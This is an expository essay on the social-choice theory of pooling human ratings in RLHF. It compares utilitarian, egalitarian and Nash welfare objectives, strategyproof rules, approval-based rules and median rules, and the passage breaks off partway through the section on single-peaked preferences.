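# How the Choice of Welfare Objective Changes the Cost of Truthful Rating in Shared Reward Models

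## Three ways to score a shared AI model, and what truthful rating costs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to fit a language model to people's judgements. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the model towards the preferred answers. One model normally serves everybody. When people disagree about how blunt a medical answer should be or how to handle a contested political question, any single model will suit some of them better than others.

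A developer then needs a way to compare compromises, such as by average satisfaction or by how satisfied the unhappiest person is. People who see that their answers steer the model may also stop answering honestly. Economists have long studied rules under which no one can gain by lying. Such rules usually sacrifice some welfare, and the size of the loss depends a good deal on which measure of welfare one uses.

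### From many ratings to one policy

A rater, in this setting, is a person whose feedback trains the model and who cares which model results. The pipeline, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe it, begins when a rater sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. The developer pools the marks of all raters and fits a reward model to them: a function r that gives every response a score. The fit usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a rater prefers response y to response z is

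1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

Responses with equal scores each win half the time, and if y leads by 2 points, it wins about 88% of the time. Finally, the developer trains the policy, which gives the probability of each possible response to a prompt. Training pushes the policy towards high-scoring responses but penalizes it for drifting far from the starting model.

Pooled data doesn't show which raters preferred which responses. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with a small example in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*. Half the raters value responses A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half value them at 0, ½ and 1. Every pair splits evenly in the pooled comparisons, so all three responses get the same score, and chance variation in the sample may then put A or C ahead. Choosing either one leaves half the raters with nothing, although B would have given everyone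 ½. Zhong and colleagues instead keep the two groups' comparisons separate, fit a reward function to each, and then combine the functions by an explicit rule.

Pooling is implicitly a voting rule too. Halpern and colleagues show that with unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough reward model, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random rater prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. The Borda count is an eighteenth-century voting method, and it can reward lying. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, fifteen voters rank four candidates, who earn 4 points for a first place down to 1 for a last. Candidate z beats x by 52 points to 51. One voter's true order is y, x, z, w, so this voter prefers x to z. If the voter moves x up to first place and z down to last, x wins by 52 to 51.

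Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe a cruder lie that works on pooled RLHF itself. They assume that labels are noisy, so a rater usually marks the preferred response but sometimes marks the other, more often when the two are close. A rater who labels as if every preference were stronger than it is marks the preferred responses more consistently, which shifts the pooled frequencies further towards them. In their model this always benefits the rater, and exaggerating more always brings a larger benefit. The rater needs to know nothing about the other raters. This weakens a common defence of manipulable voting rules, also reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that lying well would take detailed information about every other voter and a lot of computation.

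Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled RLHF gives raters no reward for lying if they never waver, because they then have nothing left to exaggerate. Lying still pays off in the Borda example, where every voter is also perfectly consistent. The difference seems to lie in how the scores are used. Wojtowicz and colleagues have the trained model choose between two responses with the fitted probabilities, so each label shifts the outcome slightly in its own direction and an honest label is always best. If a policy instead always gives the top-scoring response, a well-placed lie can change which response it gives when the scores are close.

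This analysis of when raters would gain by misreporting doesn't measure how often hired raters do so. Still, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats raters as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers. Collecting ratings then becomes a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people who act in their own interest.

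### Three measures of welfare

Suppose k raters share one policy, and write u₁, u₂, …, u_k for the utility that each rater expects from it. The three objectives are:

- Utilitarian welfare, the average: (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k) / k.
- Egalitarian or max-min welfare, the utility of the worst-off rater: min(u₁, u₂, …, u_k).
- Nash welfare, the geometric mean: (u₁ × u₂ × … × u_k)^(1/k).

Zhong and colleagues treat all three objectives as averages from one family, with a single parameter that sets how heavily low utilities count. Nash welfare falls between the other two.

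In an example with three raters and two policies, the lopsided policy gives the raters utilities of 9, 9 and 1, and the even policy gives each rater 5.

| Policy | Utilities | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 9, 9, 1 | 6.33 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Even | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The lopsided policy is better on the utilitarian measure, but the even policy is better on the other two, though only slightly on the Nash measure.

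The best-known argument for the utilitarian objective is John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. If society's preferences over risky prospects obey the axioms of expected utility, and if society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports the objection that these utilities may have no connection to anyone's well-being, which the philosopher John Broome calls the standard objection.

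Defenders of the egalitarian objective give priority to the worst-off. They argue that further gains for raters whom the model already serves well do not make up for leaving someone with almost nothing. They usually cite John Rawls's difference principle, although Rawls applied it to "primary goods" such as rights and income rather than to welfare. Max-min training of language models optimizes this objective.

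Nash welfare comes from John Nash's 1950 analysis of bargaining, in which two people either agree on an outcome or fall back on a disagreement point. *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023) restates his result that four axioms single out the agreement that maximises the product of the two people's gains. One axiom is that changing the units of a person's utility does not change the chosen agreement. Many also like the product as a compromise, because it is zero if anyone gets zero but still rises when the well-off gain.

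### Truthful rules and their price

A rule takes everyone's ratings and returns a policy. It is strategyproof if no rater can get a better outcome by misreporting, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to RLHF. An honest rater labels according to a true reward function, and the rule is strategyproof if labelling according to some other reward function never raises the rater's expected utility. The definition uses expected utility because labels are noisy and some rules use chance, so a rater who misreports can get a better outcome once without gaining on average.

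It is easy to find a strategyproof rule, such as one that always returns the same policy or always follows one fixed rater, but hard to find a good one. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if raters may hold any ranking, and a rule must name a single winner and can name any of at least three options, then the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships. A rule can avoid this result by choosing partly at random or by assuming limits on what raters can want, but these approaches usually have drawbacks.

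The approximation ratio measures how much a rule loses compared with the best achievable outcome. For utilities, it is the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare under the rule, in the worst case over everything the raters might want (Lam, Aziz and Walsh, 2023, *Nash Welfare and Facility Location*). For costs, the fraction is inverted, so the cost under the rule is divided by the lowest achievable cost. *Search and Verification for Strategyproof Facility Location on Metric Graphs* (2026) uses this form. (Facility location, the problem of placing one shared point near many people's ideal points, supplies much of the theory.) Both ratios are at least 1, and 1 means no loss. Kleine Buening and colleagues put the rule's welfare on top, so a ratio of 1/k in their paper is a ratio of k here.

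In the three-rater example above, the loss from returning the wrong policy depends heavily on the objective. Returning the even policy when the aim is utilitarian lowers welfare by a factor of 19/15, or about 1.27. Returning the lopsided policy lowers it by a factor of 5 when the aim is egalitarian and 1.16 when it is Nash. Lam and colleagues define Nash welfare as the raw product of utilities, without the root, which turns the 1.16 into 125/81, or about 1.54. The gap between the two conventions becomes very large with many raters, so a raw-product ratio can be compared with other ratios only after taking its k-th root.

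The same loss can also produce very different ratios depending on whether it is measured in cost or utility. Suppose satisfaction runs from 0 to 1 and cost is 1 minus satisfaction. If the best policy has an average cost of 0.1 and the rule's policy has an average cost of 0.2, the cost ratio is 2, while the utility ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13.

The price of strategyproofness is the smallest approximation ratio that any strategyproof rule can reach for a given objective. Establishing it requires finding a strategyproof rule with that ratio and proving that no other strategyproof rule does better.

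The price is a property of the whole class of truthful rules, whereas manipulability is how much a rater can gain by lying under a particular rule that is not strategyproof. A dictatorship has no manipulability but may still produce terrible welfare. A rule that maximises average reported utility loses no average welfare when everyone is honest, but it gives raters a reason to exaggerate. Theorists quantify manipulability by calling a rule ε-strategyproof when no lie gains a rater more than ε.

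Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the utilitarian version of Zhong and colleagues' method, which assumes honest feedback, can be manipulated. In their example, one rater disagrees strongly with all the others and overstates a preference about a feature that is otherwise irrelevant to everyone's utility. This one lie can reduce average welfare almost to zero, even though a policy close to the maximum was available. They also prove that any strategyproof rule must, in the worst case, deliver k times less average welfare than the best policy. A developer can't decide what to do from either result alone, and would want to compare the truthful rule's loss with the manipulable rule's loss after everyone has lied to their own best advantage. The second loss is called the price of anarchy, which Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*,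 define as the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare at the worst equilibrium.

When chance decides the response, the score can depend on the order of calculation. In the example with responses A, B and C and one rater from each group, a coin toss could decide between the two raters' favourites, A and C. Ex ante scoring takes each rater's expected utility first. Both expect ½, so the worst-off rater has ½, the same as under B. Ex post scoring takes the minimum in each outcome first. One rater gets 0 whichever way the coin lands, so the average minimum is 0. Nash welfare is also ½ ex ante and 0 ex post. The utilitarian average is ½ either way, because averaging over raters and averaging over coin tosses give the same answer in either order.

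Which reading fits a language model depends on how often the coin is tossed. If one toss fixes the model permanently, one rater always gets 0, and the ex post figure describes that rater's situation better. If the policy tosses the coin again for every prompt, a rater who uses the model thousands of times averages close to ½. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, in their setting, a single model with random responses can give every rater the same expected welfare as a lottery over the raters' favourite models, either exactly or as closely as desired.

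### What the utility numbers have to mean

The table above compares one person's 9 with another's 1, which requires an assumption about how ratings compare across people. Max-min welfare requires comparable levels, so that it is meaningful to say one rater is worse off than another. The utilitarian sum requires comparable units, so that a one-point gain for one rater offsets a one-point loss for another, but it does not require a common zero.

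Multiplying the third rater's utilities by 10, as if that rater had only used a longer scale, gives 9, 9 and 10 for the lopsided policy and 5, 5 and 50 for the even policy. The utilitarian ranking flips to the even policy, and the egalitarian ranking flips to the lopsided one. The Nash ranking and the Nash ratio of 1.16 don't change, because the factor of 10 multiplies both products and cancels. Shilov and colleagues find the same thing in a two-player game. Tripling one player's payoffs doesn't change the players' behaviour, but it moves the utilitarian price of anarchy from 3/2 to 13/8, while the ratio of raw Nash products stays at 9/4.

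One common fix is to normalise every rater's utilities to a standard scale before adding them up. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes that this stops anyone from dominating the sum by reporting huge numbers. It concedes that the guarantees hold only under the normalisation, and that the old objection to comparing people's utilities remains. The objection applies to RLHF because Bradley–Terry scores take their scale from how consistently a rater chooses, so a decisive rater and a rater who cares a great deal can look the same in the data.

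Rescaling a rater's utilities doesn't change which policy Nash welfare favours, but moving the zero point can. If we add 2 points to every utility in the example, the lopsided policy becomes 11, 11 and 3, with a product of 363, and the even policy becomes 7, 7 and 7, with a product of 343. Nash welfare now favours the lopsided policy, although nobody's preferences have changed. Nash himself counted gains from the disagreement point. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) lists the product of these gains as unaffected by both rescaling and shifting, a property it does not attribute to the egalitarian or utilitarian functions. But a shared language model has no obvious disagreement point, and comparisons cannot reveal one, because a constant added to all of a rater's rewards cancels out of every comparison. Zhong and colleagues fix the constant by assumption and acknowledge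 that a different constant may change which policy is best.

The choice of zero also matters for the utilitarian objective. Adding 2 points to everyone's utility leaves the utilitarian ranking unchanged but lowers the utilitarian ratio for returning the even policy from 1.27 to 1.19, and a large enough constant would make almost any rule look nearly perfect. Changing the zero can also make a rule look worse. Random dictatorship draws one rater at random and adopts that rater's favourite policy. If zero is each rater's worst outcome, no utility is negative and every rater has a 1/k chance of getting their favourite, so the utilitarian ratio cannot exceed k. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead set zero at the result of answering at random. Raters can then fall below zero, and the same rule's ratio has no upper limit.

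## Choosing from a list of responses: rankings and yes/no ratings

Suppose there is one prompt, a fixed list of m responses, and no limit on what the k raters may want. The policy is then a single response or a lottery over the list. The factor-k loss that Kleine Buening and colleagues prove for truthful rules arises in this setting. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the loss remains even if the developer learns every reported utility exactly.

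### The proof of the factor k

The proof turns an election into a rating problem by treating each candidate as a response and each voter as a rater. A fixed formula converts each voter's ranking into utilities. The favourite is worth 1 and the second choice 1 − δ, where δ is a tiny positive number. From third place down, the response in place j is worth δ(m − j), which is close to zero. A strategyproof RLHF rule applied to these utilities returns a response for every set of rankings, so it is also a voting rule under which no voter gains by submitting a false ranking.

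If the rule uses no chance, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. Its proof starts by showing that, under a truthful rule, a winning response x must still win after one rater changes their ranking without moving any response from below x to above it. Suppose another response z won instead. The old ranking must place x above z, or a rater who held it would do better by submitting the new one. The new ranking then also places x above z, so a rater who held it would do better by submitting the old one, which contradicts truthfulness.

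Now suppose everyone ranks y first and x last, so y wins. If we move x to the top of the rankings one rater at a time, x wins by the end, so the winner must switch at some rater. If there is a third response, we can show that this pivotal rater gets their favourite whatever the others report.

That leaves two kinds of truthful rule, and both can do badly:

- One rater dictates. Let the dictator rank A first and B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. The rule returns A, which has an average utility of 1/k. B would have given everyone at least 1 − δ, so the ratio approaches k as δ shrinks.
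- The rule can return only two responses. If the list has at least four, the raters may all agree that the best two are ones the rule never returns. It then delivers almost nothing, and the ratio has no upper limit.

More truthful rules are possible if a rule can choose at random. Gibbard showed in the late 1970s that a truthful rule that uses only rankings must be a lottery over two kinds of simpler rule, called unilateral rules and duples. A unilateral rule depends on only one rater's ranking, and a duple always returns one of two fixed responses.

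For randomised rules, Kleine Buening and colleagues use an instance in which each rater has a private favourite and all of them share a second choice worth almost as much. Dictatorships choose private favourites, each of which pleases only one of the k raters. Adding duples doesn't fix this, because many responses on the list could be the shared second choice and each duple can choose between only two. The duples therefore almost never pick at least one of these candidates, and if that response is the shared one, the rule misses it nearly every time.

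In this instance, a single rater could do little damage by lying to an ordinary welfare-maximising rule. With five raters and a shared response worth 0.99 to each, if one rater claimed the shared response was worth 0, its total would still be 3.96, against 1 for that rater's private favourite. A truthful rule must still reject the shared response, because being truthful on every other set of rankings limits what the rule can do on this one.

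The randomised argument has a gap here. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe Gibbard's one-rater rules as dictatorships, but a unilateral rule may also draw a rater at random and toss a coin between that rater's top two responses. This rule is truthful because a drawn rater can do no better than name their real top two. In the five-rater instance it returns the shared response half the time, so each rater expects 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.595, and the ratio is only 1.66.

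Moving the shared response further down everyone's ranking closes the gap. A unilateral rule divides its probability among the places in a ranking, so at least one of the first R places gets at most 1/R. If everyone ranks the shared response in that place, below private favourites worth nearly 1, the rule usually fails to select it, and the ratio again approaches k. This version of the construction needs many more than k² responses, but a language model has practically unlimited possible answers to a prompt.

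The length of the list matters because a developer could also ignore the ratings and pick one of the m responses uniformly at random. This gives every rater at least 1/m of what any policy could give them, so the price is at most m, which is below k when there are fewer responses than raters. Ranking-only rules can't do very much better when there are many raters. *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (2019) reports that the utilitarian ratio of any truthful ranking-only rule is at least of order m^(2/3).

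### The same rules under the other two objectives

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove their bound for average welfare. The versions for egalitarian and Nash welfare follow from results already given, as long as no utility is negative.

Random dictatorship gives each rater a 1/k chance of getting their favourite response, so each rater gets at least 1/k of the utility they would get under any other policy. This caps the utilitarian ratio at k. The minimum and geometric mean of the raters' utilities are also at least 1/k of their values under the best policy, so the ex ante egalitarian and Nash ratios are at most k too.

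The lower bound also carries over to the minimum and the geometric mean. In the instance with private favourites, a truthful rule that uses only rankings gives the raters an average of about 1/k, and neither the minimum nor the geometric mean can exceed the average. The shared response gives everyone nearly 1, so it scores nearly 1 on all three measures. For truthful rules that use only rankings, the price of strategyproofness is therefore k under all three objectives when the list is long enough.

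In one example, each of five raters values a private favourite at 1, the shared response B at 0.99, and every other response at 0.

| Rule | Expected utilities | Utilitarian | Egalitarian (ex ante) | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0.99 each | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.2 each | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rater 1 always decides | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Random dictatorship has a ratio of 4.95 in all three columns. Under the raw-product convention, its Nash ratio would be about 2,972, which is 4.95 to the fifth power.

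The fixed dictator does equally well on the utilitarian measure. Its utilitarian ratio never exceeds k if everyone's favourite is worth the same amount, such as 1. (Without that normalisation, the dictator might have very little at stake, and the ratio would be unbounded.) On the egalitarian and Nash measures, a single rater left with nothing brings the score down to 0, so the ratio is infinite, as it is for a rule that can return only two responses. A developer with a utilitarian objective can therefore avoid randomisation without weakening its worst-case guarantee, but one with an egalitarian or Nash objective gets no guarantee from a truthful rule unless the rule is randomised.

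This conclusion depends on scoring ex ante. In the five-rater example, the four raters the lottery does not select get 0, so the egalitarian and Nash scores of random dictatorship are both 0 ex post. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, argue that ex ante scoring suits rules that are truthful in expectation, because the definition of truthfulness already assumes that people judge a lottery by its expected result. Their argument is weaker when a single draw permanently determines the model.

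### Rules that read how strongly raters feel

The factor k for randomised rules is also proved only for rules that use rankings alone, and rearranging the instance doesn't remove this limit. The recipe assigns exactly one set of utilities to each ranking, so the truthfulness of an RLHF rule guarantees only that a rater with those particular utilities can't gain by submitting another ranking. Gibbard's theorem requires that nobody can gain under any utilities that fit the ranking. A rule that uses only rankings satisfies this stronger condition automatically, but a rule that uses intensities may not. *Truthful approximations to range voting* (2013) likewise notes that the characterisation of truthful rules for rankings does not extend to rules that use numerical scores.

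Without randomisation, a truthful rule can use only raters' rankings, not the intensity of their preferences. Each rater compares one certain response with another, and the ranking settles every such comparison. Two reports with the same ranking must therefore lead to the same response, since otherwise a rater whose honest report led to the worse response would submit the other report. Intensities matter when raters compare lotteries, because a ranking of A over B over C doesn't show whether the rater would prefer B for certain to a coin toss between A and C.

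No one has an explicit description of all the truthful rules for raters who maximise expected utility. Wojtowicz and colleagues, citing a 2011 survey by the economist Salvador Barberà, call this a long-standing open problem. They do have an implicit description: a rule is truthful exactly when it gives each rater their favourite item from a menu that depends only on the other raters' reports. If the menu contains lotteries, the rule can use how strongly raters prefer one response to another.

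For example, take three responses and scale each rater's utilities so that the favourite is worth 1 and the least favourite 0. The rule draws one rater at random and looks at x, the value that this rater reported for their middle response. It then returns

- the favourite with probability (4 − x²)/6,
- the middle response with probability (1 + 2x)/6,
- the least favourite with probability (1 − x)²/6.

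If the middle response is really worth v, a drawn rater who reports x expects (4 − x²)/6 + v(1 + 2x)/6. This is highest at x = v, and any other report lowers it by (x − v)²/6. Lying about the order doesn't help either, because the favourite always gets at least as much probability as the middle response, which gets at least as much as the last.

A case with two raters shows how much the extra information helps. One rater values A, B and C at 1, v and 0, and the other values them at 0, v and 1. The rankings are the same for every v between 0 and 1, so a ranking-only rule must always give B the same probability p. Its utilitarian ratio approaches 2/(1 + p) as v approaches 1, and 1/(1 − p) as v approaches 0. The best compromise is p = 1/3, which makes both limits 1.5. The quadratic lottery shifts probability towards B as v rises, and its ratio in these cases never exceeds 4/3.

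The lottery does worse when both raters value A at 1 and everything else at 0, because it still returns A only two-thirds of the time. So this example alone doesn't show that using intensities reduces the overall welfare loss from requiring truthfulness. *Truthful approximations to range voting* shows that it does for three candidates and the utilitarian objective, using a construction based on a quadratic lottery.

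How far such gains could go with long lists is harder to say, but some limits are known. Brandt, in *Coordinating Charitable Donations*, lists two theorems for people with linear utilities, which here means expected utility. Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 that only dictatorial rules are both strategyproof and efficient. An efficient rule never returns a policy if another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. The other theorem, due to Gibbard, covers people who each have a single favourite. It shows that random dictatorship is the only rule that is truthful, treats everyone equally and always returns a favourite they all share. A developer who wants these properties loses the full factor of k on all three objectives, however detailed the ratings are. To do better, the developer has to accept a rule that sometimes fails to return a policy even when it is everyone's favourite.

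### Yes/no ratings

The other way to avoid the problem is to restrict the preferences raters can have. Suppose each rater either approves or disapproves of each response and doesn't care which approved response appears. A rater's utility is then the probability that the policy returns a response they approve of. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect this kind of rating.

Under these preferences the utilitarian price falls from k to 1. The rule that achieves this returns the response with the most approvals and breaks ties uniformly at random. *Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong, 2003) shows that the rule is efficient and strategyproof. A rater who withdraws approval from a response they like can only hurt its chances, and a rater who approves of one they dislike can only help it win. The rule also maximises average utility by construction.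 In the five-rater example, B would get five approvals and each private favourite would get one.

The guarantee depends on raters being indifferent among the responses they approve of. Suppose the other raters have given A and B four approvals each, and the last rater finds both acceptable but slightly prefers A. Approving both leaves the choice to a coin toss, but approving only A makes A win. When raters have finer preferences, a yes/no form can't record them, and raters again have a reason to vote strategically.

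Returning the most-approved response also leaves minorities with nothing. If three raters approve only A and two approve only C, the policy always returns A, and the other two raters get nothing. Its egalitarian and Nash ratios are infinite because a policy that mixes A and C would give everyone something.

Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, study rules that maximise the other objectives directly. Their egalitarian rule raises the worst-off rater's utility as far as possible, then the second worst-off rater's, and so on. They use an example with three raters to show that a rater can gain by lying under this rule. Rater 1 approves A and B, rater 2 only B, and rater 3 only C. If all three are honest, the rule picks B or C with equal probability, so each rater has a 1/2 chance of getting a response they approve. If rater 1 claims to approve only A, each rater appears to approve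 a different response, and the rule picks each response with probability 1/3. Because rater 1 actually approves both A and B, their chance rises to 2/3, while the other two raters' chances fall to 1/3.

This example also gives a lower bound on the egalitarian price. Suppose a truthful rule has an egalitarian ratio of r. On the honest ratings, the best achievable minimum is 1/2, so rater 3 must get at least 1/(2r), which leaves rater 1 with at most 1 − 1/(2r). After the lie, the best minimum is 1/3, so A and B must each have probability at least 1/(3r), which gives rater 1 at least 2/(3r) under their true ratings. Because the rule is truthful, lying can't help rater 1, so 1 − 1/(2r) ≥ 2/(3r), which means r ≥ 7/6. No truthful rule for three raters can therefore guarantee more than 6/7 of the best possible minimum, even with yes/no ratings.

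### A truthful rule that leaves nobody out

Aziz and colleagues also study the conditional utilitarian rule, which is truthful and protects minorities. Each rater controls a 1/k share of the probability. The rule gives that share to the response with the most approvals overall among those the rater approves of, and splits it evenly if there is a tie. Responses with exactly the same supporters count as one. This is random dictatorship in which each dictator uses their indifference among approved responses to help as many other raters as possible. Every rater has at least a 1/k chance of getting a response they approve of.

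How well the rule performs depends on the welfare objective. If four raters approve only A and a fifth approves only C, the rule returns A 80% of the time and C 20%.

| Objective | Conditional utilitarian rule | Best possible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Egalitarian | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| Nash | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1 |

When k − 1 raters are on one side and one is on the other, the egalitarian ratio is k/2, which grows without limit as the majority grows. The Nash ratio stays at 1 because maximising the product also divides the probability in proportion to group size. For three raters, the rule's worst-case egalitarian ratio is 3/2. The rule gives each rater at least 1/3, and the best minimum can exceed 1/2 only if every two raters have an approved response in common, in which case the rule already achieves that minimum. Together with the lower bound, this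 puts the egalitarian price for three raters between 7/6 and 3/2.

The rule can also waste probability. Aziz and colleagues construct cases with k raters in which another policy would multiply everyone's utility by about a third of the cube root of k, which is about 33 with a million raters. Since everyone gains by that factor, the rule's ratio in these cases is at least that large on all three objectives. The waste is usually much smaller, and there is none with up to four raters or up to three responses. In their simulations, it was consistently low when there were few raters.

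### Truthful, efficient and fair: any two but not all three

Brandt, Brandl and colleagues (2021) proved in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* that no cleverer rule avoids this waste. With at least four responses and six raters, no rule can be strategyproof, be efficient and give every rater a positive chance of an approved response. Bogomolnaia and colleagues had conjectured this, but their own impossibility result required a guarantee of 1/k for each rater, equal treatment of raters and of responses, and at least 17 responses.

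If a rule must treat all raters alike and all responses alike, five raters are enough, and the proof fits on one slide of a later talk by Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*. It can run on the following approvals:

| Rater | Approves |
|---|---|
| 1 | A |
| 2 | A, C |
| 3 | A, D |
| 4 | B, C |
| 5 | A, B |

Swapping B and C while swapping raters 2 and 5 leaves these approvals unchanged, so B and C must have the same probability. That probability must be positive, or rater 4 would get nothing. Rater 5 dislikes C, so rater 5 gets less than 1.

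Now suppose rater 5 claims to approve B and D instead. C and D are then interchangeable, so they must have equal probability. If that probability were positive, moving C's share to A and D's share to B would help rater 1 and, according to the reported approvals, hurt nobody. An efficient rule must therefore return only A or B. Rater 5 really likes both, so they get 1 and benefit from lying.

The particular rules behave as follows on these ratings.

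| Rule | Honest policy | Rater 5 gets | Policy after the lie | Rater 5 really gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | A 74%, B 13%, C 13% | 0.87 | A 60%, B 40% | 1 |
| Egalitarian | A 50%, B 25%, C 25% | 0.75 | A 50%, B 50% | 1 |
| Most approved | A 100% | 1 | A 100% | 1 |
| Conditional utilitarian | A 80%, B 10%, C 10% | 0.9 | A 60%, B 20%, C 10%, D 10% | 0.8 |

The Nash and egalitarian rules are efficient and leave nobody out, but both reward the lie. Returning the most-approved response gives rater 4 nothing. The conditional utilitarian rule makes the liar worse off by keeping some probability on C and D, as the last row shows. Judging by the reports, moving that probability to A and B would make rater 1 better off and no one worse off, so it would be wasted if rater 5 honestly approved B and D.

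Dropping the symmetry requirements makes the proof much longer. Brandl and colleagues used a computer to search for a contradiction, which was feasible because whether a policy is efficient depends only on which responses have positive probability. The resulting proof runs through 386 sets of approvals. In this proof, a lie counts as successful only if it raises the rater's probability of getting an approved response from zero to a positive number, or from less than 1 to exactly 1. No efficient rule that gives every rater some chance of an approved response can prevent even these drastic lies.

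The theorem affects the price of strategyproofness under the egalitarian and Nash objectives. A policy that gives each rater an approved response with probability 1/k is always available, so the best score on either objective is always positive, and a rule with a finite ratio can never leave a rater with zero. With at least six raters and four responses, the theorem implies that any such rule that is also truthful is sometimes inefficient. This conflict does not arise under the utilitarian objective, which allows a rule to leave a rater with zero.

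### How much a lie can gain

Since the Nash and egalitarian rules can't be made truthful without giving something up, a developer may want to know how much a rater can gain by lying. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) measures this by the incentive ratio, the largest factor by which a rater can multiply their own utility by lying. The ratio is 2 for the Nash rule. For the egalitarian rule it grows in proportion to the number of responses, so one rater may gain a great deal when the list is long. In the five-rater example, lying multiplies rater 5's utility by 1.15 under the Nash rule and by 1.33 under the egalitarian rule.

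Aziz and colleagues also simulated both rules on randomly generated approvals. Under either rule, someone could gain by lying in almost every set of approvals. The gains were never substantial under the Nash rule but could be much larger under the egalitarian rule. The argument that people won't bother to lie because lying well is too much trouble is therefore stronger for the Nash rule.

Aziz and colleagues prove that the bound of 2 holds beyond yes/no ratings, for any concave utility over the shares that responses receive. This includes ordinary expected utility with intensities. They also show that no rule can have a lower incentive ratio if it guarantees groups a fair share, meaning that raters who all approve a common response get an average utility of at least their fraction of the population.

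The egalitarian rule becomes truthful, in a weaker sense, if the developer can stop raters from enjoying responses they claimed to dislike. In the three-rater example, rater 1 pretended to dislike B and then benefited from it anyway. Without access to B, rater 1 would have got 1/3 from the lie instead of 2/3. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin compare cable television, where a broadcaster can block a channel for one household, with over-the-air broadcasting, where the broadcaster can't. A single policy shared by everyone is like over-the-air broadcasting.

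The factor of 2 limits one rater's gain, not the price of anarchy, so a developer can't compare it directly with the factor of k that random dictatorship may lose.

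## One disputed trait, with loss measured as distance

The proofs of the factor k rely on raters whose rankings follow no pattern, but many real disagreements are more orderly. If raters differ only over how blunt a model should be, the possible policies lie along a line from gentle to harsh. Each rater has one ideal point and, of two policies on the same side of it, prefers the closer one, so a rater whose ideal is 4 will prefer 5 to 8. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that raters may hold any ranking.

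Facility location also specifies how much each rater loses. *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money* (Procaccia and Tennenholtz, 2013) studies a version in which rater i has an ideal point xᵢ, the rule picks a point y, and the rater's loss is the distance |y − xᵢ|. The "facility" could be a library on a street or a national tax rate, and here it is the model's bluntness. Each rater privately knows their ideal point and reports a number. A developer could also narrow down a rater's ideal point from ordinary comparisons, since a rater who prefers an answer of bluntness 4 to one of bluntness 6 must have an ideal point below 5.

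The utilitarian objective is now to minimize the total distance, and the egalitarian objective is to minimize the distance for the worst-off rater. All ratios are ratios of these distances. The running example has three raters with ideal points at 0, 2 and 10 on a line that continues in both directions.

### The median and its phantoms

The median report minimises total distance. We can pair the lowest rater with the highest, the second lowest with the second highest, and so on. For any point between the two members of a pair, the total distance to them equals the gap between them, and for any point outside the gap it is larger. The median lies inside every gap, and if the number of raters is odd, it is also the ideal point of the one rater without a partner. In the example, the median is 2, with a total distance of 2 + 0 + 8 = 10, and the mean is 4, with a total of 12.

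The median is also strategyproof. A rater whose ideal point is above the median changes nothing by reporting a higher number. The rater can move the median only by reporting a number below it, which pushes it down, away from the rater's ideal. Under the mean, by contrast, the rater at 10 could report 28 and move the result from 4 to exactly 10. Procaccia and Tennenholtz note that the median is also group strategyproof, meaning that raters who coordinate their lies can't all gain.

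So the utilitarian price of strategyproofness is 1, compared with k for ranking-only rules on a long list of responses. This depends on every rater losing the same amount per step. Suppose two raters at 0 lose 1 unit per step and a third, at 10, loses 100 per step. The median is 0, which gives a total loss of 1,000, while a policy at 10 would give a total loss of 20.

The median can also be justified without measuring loss. It beats or ties every other point in a majority vote, because at least half the raters are on its side of any alternative. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) studied rules that ask each rater only for an ideal point. He showed that every such rule that is truthful, efficient and treats raters alike takes the median of the real reports and some fixed, made-up ones, called phantoms. Adding phantoms doesn't affect truthfulness, because a rater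 can't change them, just as a rater can't change other raters' reports.

With k raters, a rule of this kind has k − 1 phantoms. In the three-rater example, the two phantoms can produce quite different rules:

- With one phantom far below the raters and one far above, the rule returns the ordinary median.
- With both far below, it returns the lowest report.
- With both at 5, it returns 5 unless all three raters are on the same side of 5, in which case it returns the report closest to 5.

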